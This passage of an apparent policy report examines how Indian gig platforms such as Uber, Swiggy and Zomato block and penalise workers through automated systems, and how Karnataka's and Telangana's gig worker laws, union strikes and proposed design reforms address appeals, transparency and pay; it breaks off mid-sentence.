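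A deadline for deciding appeals works only if something happens when the platform misses it. The simplest rule is that the account reopens automatically, except in serious safety cases, where a senior manager would have to extend the block and give reasons. The deadline also has to be short compared with the penalty. Kumar and Narayanan's model notice has a 72-hour suspension and an appeal that takes 24 to 72 hours. A worker who appealed immediately and waited the full 72 hours would win only after serving the whole suspension, leaving compensation as the only useful remedy.

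Finally, the platform should keep a log of reversals with the cause of each error, such as poor light, a cropped uniform or an accident caused by someone else. If half of the overturned selfie flags came after sunset, engineers could relax the night-time threshold or ask for a second photo. But the log can be misleading if it is used directly to train the software. If a wrongly blocked worker gives up and joins another app, there is no reversal to log, and the data would count the block as correct. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed.

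### When it is right to block first

Some accusations justify blocking an account before hearing from the worker. If a passenger reports an assault, letting the driver keep working while staff investigate could expose other passengers to serious harm. The same applies when a stranger may be using a verified electrician's account to enter homes. The case for blocking first is weaker for fraud, since the loss is usually money, but advance warning would give a dishonest worker time to repeat the fraud.

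Platforms do face a lot of fraud. In Outlook Business' *Inside Zomato’s Karma Score*, a January 2026 report of a podcast interview, Goyal described riders who mark orders as delivered and keep the food, or who take cash, promise to return with change and never do. He said Zomato removes close to 5,000 delivery workers a month, and only for repeated problems. Some customers also cheat to get refunds, by putting their own hair in the food or using AI to add insects to photos. Customer fraud is therefore a reason to act faster against customers and to be more careful about punishing riders on a customer's word.

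"Safety" and "fraud" can cover minor mistakes as well as serious misconduct. Uber says it may remove a driver's access without notice for safety reasons or when it concludes that the driver has committed fraud. Its examples of missteps under fraud include submitting a photocopy or a document that is not fully visible, and those under safety include a badly lit selfie. If Uber could immediately block drivers for anything under either heading, a driver with a poor phone camera would have no more protection than one accused of assault.

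An immediate block should therefore depend on the harm that could happen during the next day or so, not on which policy heading the misconduct falls under. Uber's deactivation rules for drivers in Virginia come closer to this, because they define serious misconduct as a danger to safety, fraud, discrimination or a comparable threat, though Uber decides what counts. An immediate block should be provisional, with a reviewer assigned the same day. As the T-shirt penalty shows, uniform checks should never lead to one, because the company can ask the rider to put the shirt on.

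Refunding customers without having to find someone at fault is also a good principle. Goyal said that in about 50 to 70% of disputed cases, Zomato refunds the customer and lets the rider keep working, and that it often bears the cost when blame is unclear. To judge who is more likely at fault, Zomato uses a "karma score" based on each side's history, and Goyal admitted that the company sometimes gets it wrong. If unproven complaints count toward the score, one mistaken complaint makes the next one more believable, so a complaint should be deleted from the score once the person is cleared.

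### What the platforms publish

Uber publishes the most detail of the three large platforms compared here on how workers can challenge penalties and deactivations, and Swiggy publishes much less. The table compares the platforms' published channels with the recommendations Privacy International released in March 2026.

| | Privacy International's recommendation | Uber, for drivers in India | Swiggy, for delivery workers |
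|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Specific to the worker, with the data used | Message in the app with the reason | General promise to communicate outcomes |
| How to appeal | Contact details of a person, and a way to add information | Regional phone lines; an in-app Review Center that accepts photos and recordings | A platform called Voice of DE, helplines and support centres |
| Who decides | Trained staff, whose role and authority the company discloses | Uber's investigators | Not stated |
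| Time limit | The company publishes the expected time | By phone, 24 hours, or up to 5 days for safety cases; in the Review Center, varies by case | "Timely", without a figure |
| During the review | No recommendation on pay | Account stays deactivated | Not stated |
| Further appeal | The company explains any escalation between teams | None | Not stated |

Uber's 24-hour promise is better than anything Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees described, if Uber keeps it. Taqi's experience predates the current wording, so it can't show whether Uber does. A driver who uses the Review Center may also wait longer than one who phones. Under the phone procedure, an agent calls drivers whose accounts Uber restores, but the drivers it turns down, who have the most reason to ask questions, get only a notification or email.

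Uber promises its drivers in the United States, in *Fairness in the driver seat*, that a real person evaluates every appeal. The Virginia rules add same-day written notice. Uber's page for India offers immediate human review of rejected selfies, and warnings "when possible". The company evidently has the systems to offer Indian drivers the fuller protections.

Swiggy's *Stakeholder Engagement and Grievance Redressal Policy* (2025) gives suppliers a toll-free number, a web portal and the email address of the audit committee's chairman for reporting misconduct. The only number it lists for delivery workers is a medical hotline. Riders may find other numbers in their app, and Fairwork was satisfied with Swiggy's appeals in 2024, so Swiggy may have a working process that the policy doesn't describe. But nobody outside the company can use the policy to check whether a rider's appeal took too long.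 In *An Update on Our Delivery Partner Focused Initiatives* (2021), Swiggy promised that by March 2022 riders anywhere in India would be able to reopen a ticket if the outcome was unsatisfactory. The 2025 policy does not mention reopening tickets.

According to Fairwork, Zomato's workers can still open the app after deactivation, contact a person and appeal. Without that access, deactivated workers, who most need an in-app appeal, could not use it.

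None of these channels has a decision-maker from outside the company. Karnataka's rules would move in that direction by adding a dispute committee at each platform, with at least three senior gig workers on it (Deccan Herald's *Govt notifies rules for gig workers law*). However, companies including Swiggy and Zomato's owner have challenged the law in court (The News Minute's *Swiggy, Zepto, IAMAI move Karnataka HC against Gig Workers Act*).

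Indian platforms do not appear to publish how many deactivations workers appeal or how many appeals succeed. The closest figure is Goyal's 5,000 removals a month, which comes without a reversal rate. If one removal in ten were wrong, 500 people a month would lose their accounts unfairly, but no public data shows whether the real share is higher or lower. Zomato's (2026) annual disclosure reports complaints received and complaints still pending, but a complaint that the company rejected and one that restored a rider's account both count as no longer pending.

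A useful disclosure would give, for each ground, the number of flags, blocks, appeals and reversals, and the median time to a decision. Privacy International's model register includes a 10% reversal rate, but that figure is an invented example.

### Signs of a sham process

An auditor who obtains those figures, or a few dozen workers' case files, should look for these signs:

- **Reviewers almost never reverse a decision.** In the selfie example, competent reviewers overturn about a third of the software's flags. If a platform blocks first and reviews only on appeal, a reversal rate near zero is plausible only if its software is far more accurate than the example assumes or the wrongly blocked workers don't appeal.
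- **Reviews take seconds**, or one employee closes hundreds of cases in a shift.
- **Many workers get the same reason.** Privacy International gives an example of poor practice in which a text message tells a driver that he is above the local fraud threshold, and what percentage of workers are in the same category. It sounds precise, but the driver still doesn't know which trips counted against him.
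- **The reason has no record behind it.** The Urban Company worker who lost sofa-cleaning jobs was told of a customer complaint, but he had received no message, email or notification about one.
- **The appeal goes back to the software**, or to someone who can only read out its decision.
- **Workers lose access after complaining.** Besides the blocked IDs after protests, an interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan that managers control some workers' WhatsApp groups and can remove a member who raises a complaint. Removal also cuts that worker off from colleagues who could confirm the story.

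A high reversal rate doesn't prove fairness either, because the software may be flagging workers carelessly and forcing them to appeal to correct its mistakes. The auditor can test the reviewers directly by adding cases with known answers to their queue, such as a selfie of a rider clearly wearing the company T-shirt and a photo of someone else. A reviewer who examines the evidence should clear the first and uphold the second, so one who upholds both is only confirming what the software decided.

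## What Indian law requires of automated management

Indian law now requires some of these safeguards, including written reasons for blocking a worker and a deadline for deciding a complaint, but only in states whose legislatures have adopted them. Karnataka's law deserves the closest attention because it regulates the software as well as welfare benefits, and because several large platforms are challenging it in court.

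### What central law covers

Under the Code on Social Security, platforms help fund social insurance by contributing 1% to 2% of their annual turnover, up to 5% of what they pay gig workers, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). The Code gives workers no way to contest a blocked ID.

Ride-hailing drivers get slightly more protection. The road transport ministry's Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines of 2025 entitle drivers who own their cars to at least 80% of the driver's fare and require refresher training for drivers whose ratings are in the lowest 2%. Because that cut-off is relative, it selects 2,000 of every 100,000 drivers, even if all of them are rated 4.8 or higher. Neither rule requires pay for waiting time or helps drivers whom an app has wrongly blocked, and states may choose whether to follow the guidelines.

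Workers also have a weaker right to their own records than the UK drivers who obtained theirs from Uber. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides for a summary of the personal data a company holds and what the company does with it. That summary could be monthly totals, but a pay audit needs the time, distance and payment for every order.

### Contracts and the right to refuse work

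The *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* replaced an ordinance and applies from 30 May 2025. It covers sectors including ride-hailing, delivery, logistics and professional services. Its definition of a platform includes both companies whose staff use data to make decisions and companies that leave decisions to software. A company therefore can't escape the Act by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

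Section 12 requires contracts to be transparent about payments, deductions, incentives and how the platform calculates them. The platform must give workers 14 days' notice before changing a term.

How much this protects riders from sudden pay cuts depends on the wording of the contract. If the contract states a rate per kilometre, the platform must give 14 days' notice before cutting it. If it states only that pay varies with demand, weather and order size, the platform can argue that a lower rate at four in the afternoon doesn't change the contract. Blinkit's rates move several times a day, so the second kind of contract is more likely in quick commerce. An auditor should check whether the contract states any specific pay rates.

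Contracts must also state the worker's right to refuse tasks, but section 12 does not protect workers from the consequences of refusing. A platform in Karnataka could include the right in its contract and still delay offers to riders whose acceptance rate falls below 85%, as a logistics company in Delhi did to the worker Fairwork interviewed.

### Section 13 as a checklist

Section 13, titled "Transparency in respect of Automated Monitoring and Decision Making Systems", requires platforms to tell workers the *procedure* for seeking information about the parameters that affect their working conditions, such as those behind fares, earnings and customer feedback. Platforms don't have to publish the parameters themselves, and the Act does not specify what a reply to a worker's request must contain.

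Karnataka's 2024 draft bill would have placed a stronger duty on platforms than the final Act, under which workers have to ask for information. The draft would have required platforms to inform workers about work parameters, rating systems, how they categorise workers, and how automated systems affect working conditions, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2024*.

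The state's detailed rules add little to this. According to a summary by the legal directory Legal 500, Rule 10 requires platforms to publish a channel for questions about fares, earnings and customer feedback. Legality Simplified's *Karnataka Issues Final Rules for Platform-Based Gig Workers, 2025* adds that platforms must reply within five working days.

An auditor can turn these duties into six tests:

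| Test | How to check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The app explains how to ask about automated decisions | Open the app with a worker and look for the explanation | Section 13(1) |
| The explanation is in simple language that the worker knows | Ask the worker to read it and describe the next step | Section 13(1): Kannada, English or another listed Indian language |
| The channel accepts questions about every automated decision that affects working conditions | Send questions about slots, offers, pay, ratings, selfie checks and blocks | Section 13(1), which is not limited to fares, earnings and feedback |
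| Replies arrive within five working days | Record the dates of at least 20 questions and replies | The 2025 rules |
| Replies name the parameters behind the worker's own result | Compare each reply with the worker's records | A reasonable reading of section 13(1), though the Act sets no level of detail |
| The platform takes measures against discrimination by its software | Request the written measures, the latest results and the date of the last test | Section 13(2) |

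Twenty questions are enough to show that a platform routinely replies late, but not that it is punctual. A platform that sends 14% of its replies late would still answer all 20 on time in about one of every 20 tests.

Most of the disagreement will be over the fifth test. Suppose a rider asks why a 2 km order paid ₹29. The platform could reply that pay depends on distance and demand, or that the order paid a fixed ₹16.30 plus ₹6.40 per kilometre, with no surge at that hour. Only the second reply lets the rider check the payment, but a platform could defend the first as compliant.

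For the last test, the Act lists religion, race, caste, gender, place of birth and disability. According to Legal 500, the worker database that platforms must give the state includes name, date of birth, gender, phone number, city, bank account and national identity number. An auditor could therefore use that database to test directly for only one of the six grounds, gender. To test for caste or disability, an auditor would need a voluntary survey, with the answers stored separately from the platform so that the workers' managers can't see them.

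Two other sections help workers use the information that platforms disclose. Section 18 requires platforms to provide a human point of contact, whose details appear in each worker's account. Section 17 requires platforms to make information about complaint procedures easy to find, and Rule 13 extends this requirement to information about deactivation procedures, insurance and accident support. None of these provisions requires a platform to disclose how dispatch works.

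### A 48-hour block counts as termination

Karnataka's Act defines "terminate" broadly, to include blocking or suspending a worker's access to the app, however briefly. Section 14 requires platforms to give valid written reasons and 14 days' notice before terminating a worker. They must also follow the principles of natural justice, which in practice means that the worker knows the accusation and can answer it before someone impartial. The contract must contain an exhaustive list of grounds for termination.

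Read literally, this rule prohibits much of what the apps do now. If an app in Bengaluru locked a driver out for 48 hours over a dark selfie, as Uber's did to Taqi in Mumbai, the platform would have needed to give the driver two weeks' warning. The definition of termination also covers "materially restricting" access, so a rider could argue that losing every dinner slot qualifies. A court would have to decide how much restriction is enough.

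The Act allows immediate termination only for bodily harm, with a right of appeal. The rules also allow it for sexual and violent offences under the criminal code, material or financial fraud, and other offences the welfare board may specify. Since rules can't normally override the Act that authorises them, a worker blocked immediately for fraud could challenge the fraud exception itself. If the exception survives, its scope will depend largely on what "material" means. Without a definition, a platform could classify a failed selfie as suspected account sharing, and account sharing as fraud.

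Workers take complaints to a dispute committee inside the platform. A senior manager chairs the committee, which also includes two other management members and at least three senior gig workers. At least two of its members must be women. A worker who is dissatisfied, or who has not received a written report after 14 days, can take the case to the state welfare board, whose decision is final.

The committee's deadlines are inconsistent. One subsection of the Act gives it 14 days to complete its proceedings, and another gives it 45 days to pass an order. Under the rules, it should try to finish within 15 working days. An auditor should use the 14-day deadline for the report, because if the committee misses it, the case can go to the board.

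The worker has a shorter deadline and must complain within seven working days of learning of the violation. Someone in hospital or visiting their village could easily miss it.

If a platform gives proper notice, a worker's complaint can be reviewed before the block begins, because the notice and review periods both last 14 days. A worker blocked immediately has no such protection. If the committee takes its full 45 days and the appeal takes the 30 working days that Legality Simplified reports, the worker waits about 87 days. At Zomato's average of ₹102 an hour, a rider who works ten hours a day, six days a week, would lose about ₹76,000 in that time, before fuel costs. Neither the Act nor the published summaries of the rules provide for pay during the review.

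### Pay records and the welfare fee

Section 15, titled "Income security", requires platforms to explain deductions and pay on time, but it does not guarantee any income. It is also inconsistent about timing, because one subsection permits monthly payouts and the next requires payment at least weekly.

Section 21 is the more useful provision for studying pay. It requires platforms to report every payment to a state system that verifies the welfare fee, a levy of 1% to 5% of payouts. Under the rules, each record includes the worker's ID, the amount, the date and the platform. The ID is the same on every platform, so the state, unlike any single platform, could add up what a rider earns from Swiggy, Zomato and Uber.

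The records as described omit distance, waiting time, logged-in time and refused offers. The state could use them to measure how much weekly income varies between workers, but not to tell a badly paid full-timer from a well-paid part-timer. Adding a field for logged-in minutes per day would fix this, and would also show whether a rider who leaves one app to rest is still working on another.

*Karnataka Platform-Based Gig Workers Act, 2025 rules notified* (South First, 2026) reports that registered workers get a dashboard of their payments, welfare fees and schemes, and that the state may use workers' data only for analysing social security benefits. That restriction protects privacy, but it may also prevent the state from using the best pay records in India to audit pay. Section 6 lets the board request aggregated data on the work done through a platform, so it could instead ask for the number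 of blocks and reversals, or the spread of earnings per logged-in hour.

The fee also gives platforms a small reason to favour incentives, the kind of pay that steers workers most, because the rules exclude incentives, tips and referral bonuses from the fee calculation. In the GigSaathi pilot, riders averaged ₹2,537 a week in base pay and ₹828 in incentives. A 5% fee comes to ₹127 on the base pay alone and ₹168 on the total. Moving another ₹500 from base pay into bonuses would save the platform a further ₹25. Savings this small are unlikely to drive pay policy, but a levy on all earnings would avoid the problem.

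### What Telangana changed

The Government of Telangana's *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2026* (2026) copies much of Karnataka's Act, including the procedure for seeking information and the broad definition of termination. It differs in several places that matter to an algorithmic manager:

| | Karnataka | Telangana |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change to the software | Only if a contract term changes | 14 days for any "material change" |
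| Refusing an order | Contract must state the right | Contract must state the right, without adverse consequences unless the Act or rules provide otherwise |
| Notice before a block | 14 days | 7 days, after an inquiry |
| Immediate block | Bodily harm, plus the grounds in the rules | A foreseen physical or mental threat to the customer |
| Pay rates | No power to set them | Government may set standard rates |
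| Appeal from the platform's committee | To the welfare board | None in the Act |
| Platforms that need a committee | All registered platforms | Those with at least 100 registered workers |

Indian law comes closest to controlling what a platform's system maximises where it requires notice of software changes. If a platform halved the weight its dispatch system gives to workers' income, Telangana's riders would be entitled to two weeks' notice, while Karnataka's would be entitled to notice only if the weight were in their contract.

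The Act doesn't define "material", and much depends on its meaning. A rule could define it by effect, for example as any change expected to raise or lower weekly earnings by more than 5% for any tenth of workers. That would cover a cut to the dispatch weight but not a routine map update. The rule should also let platforms make emergency changes immediately, such as halting dispatch to flooded streets.

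Protecting workers from adverse consequences when they refuse jobs would prohibit most of the ways apps now use acceptance rates. If Telangana uses its power over pay rates to set a pay floor, it will need an exception for repeated unjustified refusals, and the Act leaves room for one in the rules.

That power over pay rates is the strongest tool in either Act. The Act sets no rate, but the government may define the wage period and the method of calculation, so it could set a rate per logged-in hour. Bar and Bench's *Beyond the app* describes the final text as concerned less with minimum wages than with registration, algorithmic safeguards and welfare payments. It also reports that the Forum for Progressive Gig Workers in India objects to treating gigs like traditional jobs because this would undermine the flexibility that attracts students and part-timers. New York's experience suggests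 that this is a real risk if platforms respond to a pay floor by rationing log-ins, but a right to notice or to a reason for a block would not reduce that flexibility.

Telangana's enforcement provisions are weaker than its rights. The Act lists five kinds of dispute that workers can take to the platform's committee:

- failure to provide information about automated systems
- termination on grounds outside the contract
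- termination without notice
- unpaid or unexplained pay
- breaches of the safety standards for the sector.

The list omits discrimination by software, unannounced changes to the software, and penalties for refusing orders. The state's grievance officer handles only grievances about benefits from the welfare board. A worker punished for refusing an order therefore has a right but no procedure in the Act for enforcing it, and would have to rely on other law.

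### The promise of access to work data

On 14 November 2026 Rahul Gandhi, leader of the opposition in India's lower house of Parliament, launched Telangana's welfare scheme for gig workers in Hyderabad. The scheme provides ₹500,000 of accident insurance, ₹1 million of health cover and rest areas, according to The New Indian Express's *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana gig workers’ welfare scheme* (2026). Gandhi said workers don't have access to their data on delivery times, hours and payments, and that the state would give them details of their earnings for each delivery.

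The Act supports only the last part of that. Under Section 21, every payment goes to the state's verification system in real time, so the state could show a rider the pay for each order. The Act has no equivalent requirement for delivery times or logged-in hours. A rider would have to request those through the procedure for seeking information, and the Act does not oblige the platform to provide a copy of the records.

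An auditor could easily test this promise by picking one of a rider's working days and checking whether the rider can retrieve the pay, distance, acceptance time and delivery time of each order, plus total logged-in time, in a file that a spreadsheet can open. A rider who can retrieve only the pay can't calculate an hourly rate.

### Other states and the ILO

Three more states have passed laws or bills on registration and welfare, as the table shows. PRS Legislative Research describes the laws in Rajasthan and Bihar, and Vision IAS's *Telangana Assembly passes Gig Workers Bill* (2026) reports that Jharkhand has passed a similar bill.

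| State | Legislation | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | Act of 2023 | Registration of workers and platforms; a board to monitor welfare schemes; fines of up to ₹500,000 for a first contravention and ₹5 million for later ones |
| Bihar | Law of 2025 | Registration of workers and platforms; a board to monitor welfare schemes |
| Jharkhand | Bill open for consultation in 2025, since passed | Similar to the other states' legislation, according to Vision IAS |

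A rider who moves between Delhi and a village in Bihar can therefore have different rights in each place while using the same app.

The International Labour Organization's 2026 convention on platform work addresses automated systems more directly. The conclusions that delegates agreed in June 2025 to use as its basis would require platforms to tell workers, before they start, that software monitors them or affects their pay and access to work. Workers would also be entitled to a written explanation of such decisions and to have a person review the most serious ones, such as a refusal to pay or a deactivation. Karnataka's Section 13 requires less, since the platform has to explain only how to ask about its automated systems.

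The convention binds only countries that ratify it. Like every ILO member, India must put the new convention before the authorities responsible for legislation, but it has no obligation to ratify. Quick ratification seems unlikely, since India still hasn't ratified the ILO's 1940s conventions on freedom of association and collective bargaining. Indian states could copy the convention's wording on explanations into their own rules without waiting for ratification.

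### Enforcement so far

When Khaitan & Co reviewed Karnataka's law in late November 2025, no board had been announced and neither the registration portal nor the payment-verification system was working. The firm dates the rules to 19 November 2025, while South First reported their notification on 31 March 2026. The official gazette is the source to check when calculating legal deadlines.

The state has since formed a board, and on 1 May 2026 it opened an online complaints portal. The portal forwards each complaint to the platform's own committee, according to Chambers' *Digitizing justice grievance redressal for platform based gig workers in Karnataka*. But Siddesh's *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act* reports that on 21 May the state was still sending platforms notices to form those committees. So for at least three weeks, the portal was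 probably forwarding some complaints to committees that didn't exist. The state also sent notices accusing companies of not cooperating.

In June, Zomato's owner, Swiggy, Zepto, Urban Company, the logistics firm Valmo and an industry association asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down the Act. They argue that it conflicts with the central Code on Social Security. Under Article 254 of the Constitution, a central law prevails over a conflicting state law on subjects that both Parliament and the states may regulate, unless the President has approved the state law. The published text of Karnataka's Act records only the Governor's assent.

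The argument looks stronger against some parts of the Act than others. The companies themselves describe the central Code as covering the identification of gig workers, welfare schemes and contributions. These overlap with Karnataka's board and fee, but much less with the Act's rules on written reasons for blocking a worker and on questions about the software. Article 254 invalidates a state law only to the extent that it conflicts with central law, so the provisions on automated management could survive even if the fee does not.

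Siddesh's *Gig Workers Act* reports that on 3 July the court refused to suspend the Act. The court ordered the companies to deposit the quarter's welfare fee with it and rejected their offer of a bank guarantee. In return, the state may not take coercive steps against them until the next hearing. *Uber moves Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*, also by Siddesh, reports that Uber later joined the challenge and received the same protection. The duties still legally apply, but while that order lasts the state can't penalise most of the largest platforms for ignoring them.

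There appears to be no public count of the complaints Karnataka has received, the cases its committees have decided, the replies platforms have given under section 13 or the fines the state has imposed. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the Act has reversed any wrongful blocks.

Telangana is at an earlier stage. The Government of Telangana (2026) brought the whole Act into force on 2 June, but in August the Deccan Chronicle's *State Govt Finalises Guidelines For Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026) still gave 15 August as the likely start. Two days before the November launch, Open Magazine's *Rahul Gandhi in Hyderabad* (2026) said the state was preparing to introduce the rules and put its gig workforce at nearly 600,000. Much of the Act depends on those rules, including what workers can learn about automated systems and how platform committees operate.

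### Are the fines large enough?

Karnataka can fine a platform up to ₹5,000 for a first contravention and up to ₹100,000 for later ones. In the selfie example, having people check 1,395 flags costs about ₹23,000, so a platform that skipped the checks would save more than four times the maximum first fine.

The total fine depends on how the state counts contraventions, which the Act doesn't specify. If a platform blocks 500 workers without notice, the maximum is about ₹5 crore if each block is a contravention (₹5,000 plus 499 fines of ₹100,000), but only ₹5,000 if the whole practice counts as one. The state could settle this in its rules without amending the Act, and counting per worker would deter platforms.

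Telangana's Act sets fines for unpaid fees and withheld returns or information. A platform that refuses to provide required information risks a fine of up to ₹50,000. The Act sets no fine for blocking a worker without notice or changing the software without warning, although giving notice and warning are its most important duties for automated management.

Karnataka's rules for board meetings may be another weakness. The board has 15 members, including four for workers and four for platforms. South First reports that a meeting needs half of each group and half of the officials. If that is right, three of the four representatives on either side could prevent a meeting by staying away. Appeals against platforms should go to a panel that can decide without a full meeting.

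### Informing workers without changing the objective

A platform could comply fully with section 13 and still give workers' income no weight in dispatch. Only Telangana's power to set pay rates would directly limit the software. The information duties are therefore much weaker than a pay floor, but still useful. If 200 riders at different tiers ask the same question about slots, a union can compare the answers and find out which scores matter.

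Neither Act requires an independent technical audit. A platform could give a worker an incomplete or wrong reply, and the worker has no way to check it against the code. Karnataka's board may invite a technical expert to its meetings, but the Act gives that expert no right to inspect a platform's systems. Telangana's duty to announce software changes is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily detect an unannounced change. A state could require platforms to keep a dated log of changes to dispatch and pay, and have an inspector compare a sample of entries with the notices workers received.

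Trade secrets are a weak objection to these laws, though platforms have reasonable grounds for keeping some details private. A platform can explain one rider's payment without publishing the formula for every order in the city. An inspector could see the rest in confidence, as Fairwork already does with company documents.

The risk that riders will game the system is a better objection, but it applies mainly to methods of detecting fraud, which the rules could exempt. The rules should still cover slots, offers, pay and ratings, because a rider who learns that late cancellations reduce access to slots will probably cancel less often, which is what the platform wants.

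The cost of replying to workers is modest. If a platform has 100,000 workers in a state and 5% of them send a question each month, 5,000 replies at ten minutes each take 833 hours. At ₹200 an hour, that costs about ₹167,000 a month, or ₹1.67 per worker. Building software that retrieves the reasons for each decision would cost more at the start, but a company also needs those reasons to check its own penalties.

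The welfare fee is a larger expense, and the platforms' complaint about paying twice deserves an answer. A platform with a turnover of ₹1,000 crore, all of it in Karnataka, that pays workers ₹400 crore in per-order fees would owe ₹10 crore under a central contribution of 1% of turnover and ₹4 crore under a state fee of 1% of payouts. Karnataka's Act counts the state fee towards the central contribution, which would keep the total at ₹10 crore. If the central government doesn't accept that deduction, the platform would pay ₹14 crore. A state can't settle this alone, so the central government should confirm in writing whether it will accept the deduction.

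## Giving workers a say over the rules

A rider can win every appeal and still earn too little, because appeals enforce the platform's rules, and those rules allow a low rate card. To change the rules, workers need bargaining power, a part in designing the software, or a different kind of platform.

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at a warehouse | Payouts there | The platform, under pressure | Higher payouts, sometimes only for days |
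| Pressure on a state government | Fares and duties for every platform | The state | Promises, then rules under a new law |
| Testing features with workers | A feature before its release | The platform | No known trial by an Indian platform |
| Public catalogue of harmful designs | Screens, notices and pay terms | The platform, which reports voluntarily | A proposal |
| Portable work records | How easily workers can switch apps | A neutral body | A proposal |
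| Driver fees instead of commission | How the platform earns money | The company or cooperative | In use in ride-hailing |
| Cooperative ownership | Who controls the platform | A board that includes drivers | Many registered drivers, few rides |

### Strikes that raise pay for a few days

When quick-commerce riders in Delhi went on strike by switching off their IDs, the company quickly raised payouts. But Kumar and Narayanan mention no written terms obliging the company to keep paying the higher rate.

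Riders in Green Park told Sekharan and colleagues that managers raise payouts for a few days after a strike, then cut them below the level that caused the strike. Nobody has checked this against pay records, but it is plausible. According to Sekharan and colleagues, algorithms set quick-commerce pay alongside some manual controls, which managers use during rain or strikes. A manager could therefore end a strike with a temporary override and leave the pay formula unchanged.

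Suppose a rider delivers 15 orders a day at ₹28 each, in line with the GigSaathi weekly records. A one-day strike costs the rider ₹420. If the payout then rises to ₹32, the rider earns an extra ₹60 a day and recovers the loss in seven working days. If the rise lasts only five days, the rider is still ₹120 short, and a cut to ₹26 would cost another ₹30 a day compared with the original rate.

How long a pay rise lasts therefore matters as much as its size. A useful agreement would state the rate in rupees, how long it applies, and how much notice the company must give before changing it. It would also protect strikers' accounts, since an interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan that platforms have blocked some protesters. Sekharan and colleagues call workers' current protests "reactionary and fragmented" and argue that continuous pay records would help unions choose their demands. These records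 would also show when a company had reversed a rise.

### What the Telangana talks settled

A state government can change the rules for every platform at once. Gig workers in Telangana held a flash strike on 22 July 2026, and their unions then called an indefinite strike from 8 August. According to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana gig workers defer strike by 10 days after govt assurance* (2026), the state summoned eight companies, including Uber, Swiggy, Zomato and Blinkit, to an emergency meeting.

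On 7 August a labour official mediated between the unions and the companies, and the labour minister then met the unions separately. The unions postponed the strike for ten days. The news agency ANI gives the fullest account in *Telangana Gig Workers Postpone Strike for 10 Days After Govt Assurance* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Government Holds Emergency Meet Ahead of Gig Workers' Strike* (2026) reports the demands that most directly concern the software.

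| Demand | What it would change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum base fare, with rates per kilometre and per minute | Pay for rides and goods transport | Transport officials asked for more time |
| An end to the ten-minute delivery option | The speed target | No published response |
| A return to the earlier payout structure | The pay formula | No published response |
| Rules under Telangana's gig workers' Act, and a welfare board | Workers' rights to notice and information | The minister promised to speed both up |
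| Commercial registration for private vehicles used on the apps | Who may work | No decision reported at the talks |

The unions got assurances from the state but apparently none from the platforms. These accounts mention no commitment by any platform on dispatch, pay or penalties.

The assurance about rules may have added little. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana set to roll out gig workers' welfare law from Aug 15* (2026) reported on 4 August that the state had already finalised guidelines for the Act, but Paul (2026), in *Telangana*, quotes a labour official who said on 7 August that they were still pending. The unions' earlier pressure may have sped up the guidelines, but the law's start was then delayed. By mid-November the state had new rules, which go beyond social security, according to Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026).

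The unions have made less progress on fares. On 4 September, well after the ten days had run out, they were still asking for the minimum fares, and a minister again promised to look into it (The Siasat Daily's *Gig workers meet Ponnam to discuss issues faced, assured action* (2026)). A per-minute rate would pay drivers for time spent in traffic. At ₹1 a minute, a driver would earn ₹25 more for a trip that takes 40 minutes instead of 15, but nothing for the wait before the trip.

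Auto and transport unions called off a separate strike in late August. A union leader said the state had proposed a three-way body of the labour department, unions and platforms to deal with fares and private vehicles, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana auto strike averted as govt agrees to 10 of 14 demands* (2026). Such a body could also discuss the software's rules, but only if the platforms had to disclose their pay formulas and any changes to those formulas.

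### Testing features with workers before release

Kumar and Narayanan recommend that platforms regularly involve workers in designing their apps and algorithms, and pay or otherwise reward them for it. They argue that platforms would benefit too, because workers might stay longer.

A platform could recruit a panel of riders from different tiers, areas and working patterns, and show them each rule change before release. If it planned to raise the target for a ₹600 bonus from 40 trips to 45, last month's records would show how many riders finished with 40 to 44 trips and would have lost the bonus. The panel could then ask for a smaller increase or a partial bonus.

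A panel's size limits which harms it can find. A random panel of 12 riders has a 93% chance of including someone affected by a change that harms one rider in five, but only a 22% chance if the change harms one in 50. To find rare harms, the panel needs results from the records of all riders as well as its own experience.

The panel also needs some power, because if the platform can ignore it, its main use is to catch confusing screens. A stronger version would let the panel delay a change by two weeks. It would also require the platform to publish its reasons when it overrules the panel.

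No Indian platform has publicly reported a trial of this kind. One worker told Kumar and Narayanan that his company makes decisions without consulting workers. Another, who often gets orders in the opposite direction to his travel, suggested something such a panel could consider, software that would offer him orders along his route. The closest Indian example comes from outside the platforms, where the GigSaathi team changed its chatbot after riders struggled with it.

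### A public catalogue of harmful designs

Indian government guidelines prohibit dark patterns in consumer apps. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick people into choices they did not intend. Sekharan and colleagues point out that no such rule covers the apps that workers use.

Kumar and Narayanan propose that the government and universities maintain a public catalogue of harmful designs in gig work. Platforms would check their own apps against it and voluntarily report what they had fixed. The draft catalogue has nine entries, each with remedies, and the table shows six of these entries.

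| Harmful design | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| A countdown of 5 to 10 seconds on each offer | Hold the offer for 30 to 60 seconds, with one extension |
| Incentive targets that change without warning | Fixed terms, with 7 to 14 days' notice of changes |
| Ratings that punish workers for traffic or slow kitchens | Automatic corrections, and no penalty for the first two flagged events in a month |
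| Pay that the app hides until the job is done | The full formula on the offer, and a receipt with a dispute button beside each item |
| Tracking permissions that come as one bundle | A separate switch for each, and a list of the data collected in the last 24 hours |
| Unpredictable work | Bookable slots with a minimum hourly income, and a top-up within 24 hours |

An auditor could check most of these remedies on a worker's phone in an afternoon. A visible formula would also let workers catch mistakes. Kumar and Narayanan's own mock-up of a good offer shows why. It promises ₹168 to ₹192 and lists a base of ₹90, ₹48 for distance, a surge multiplier of 1.2 and fees of ₹6. Those figures come to

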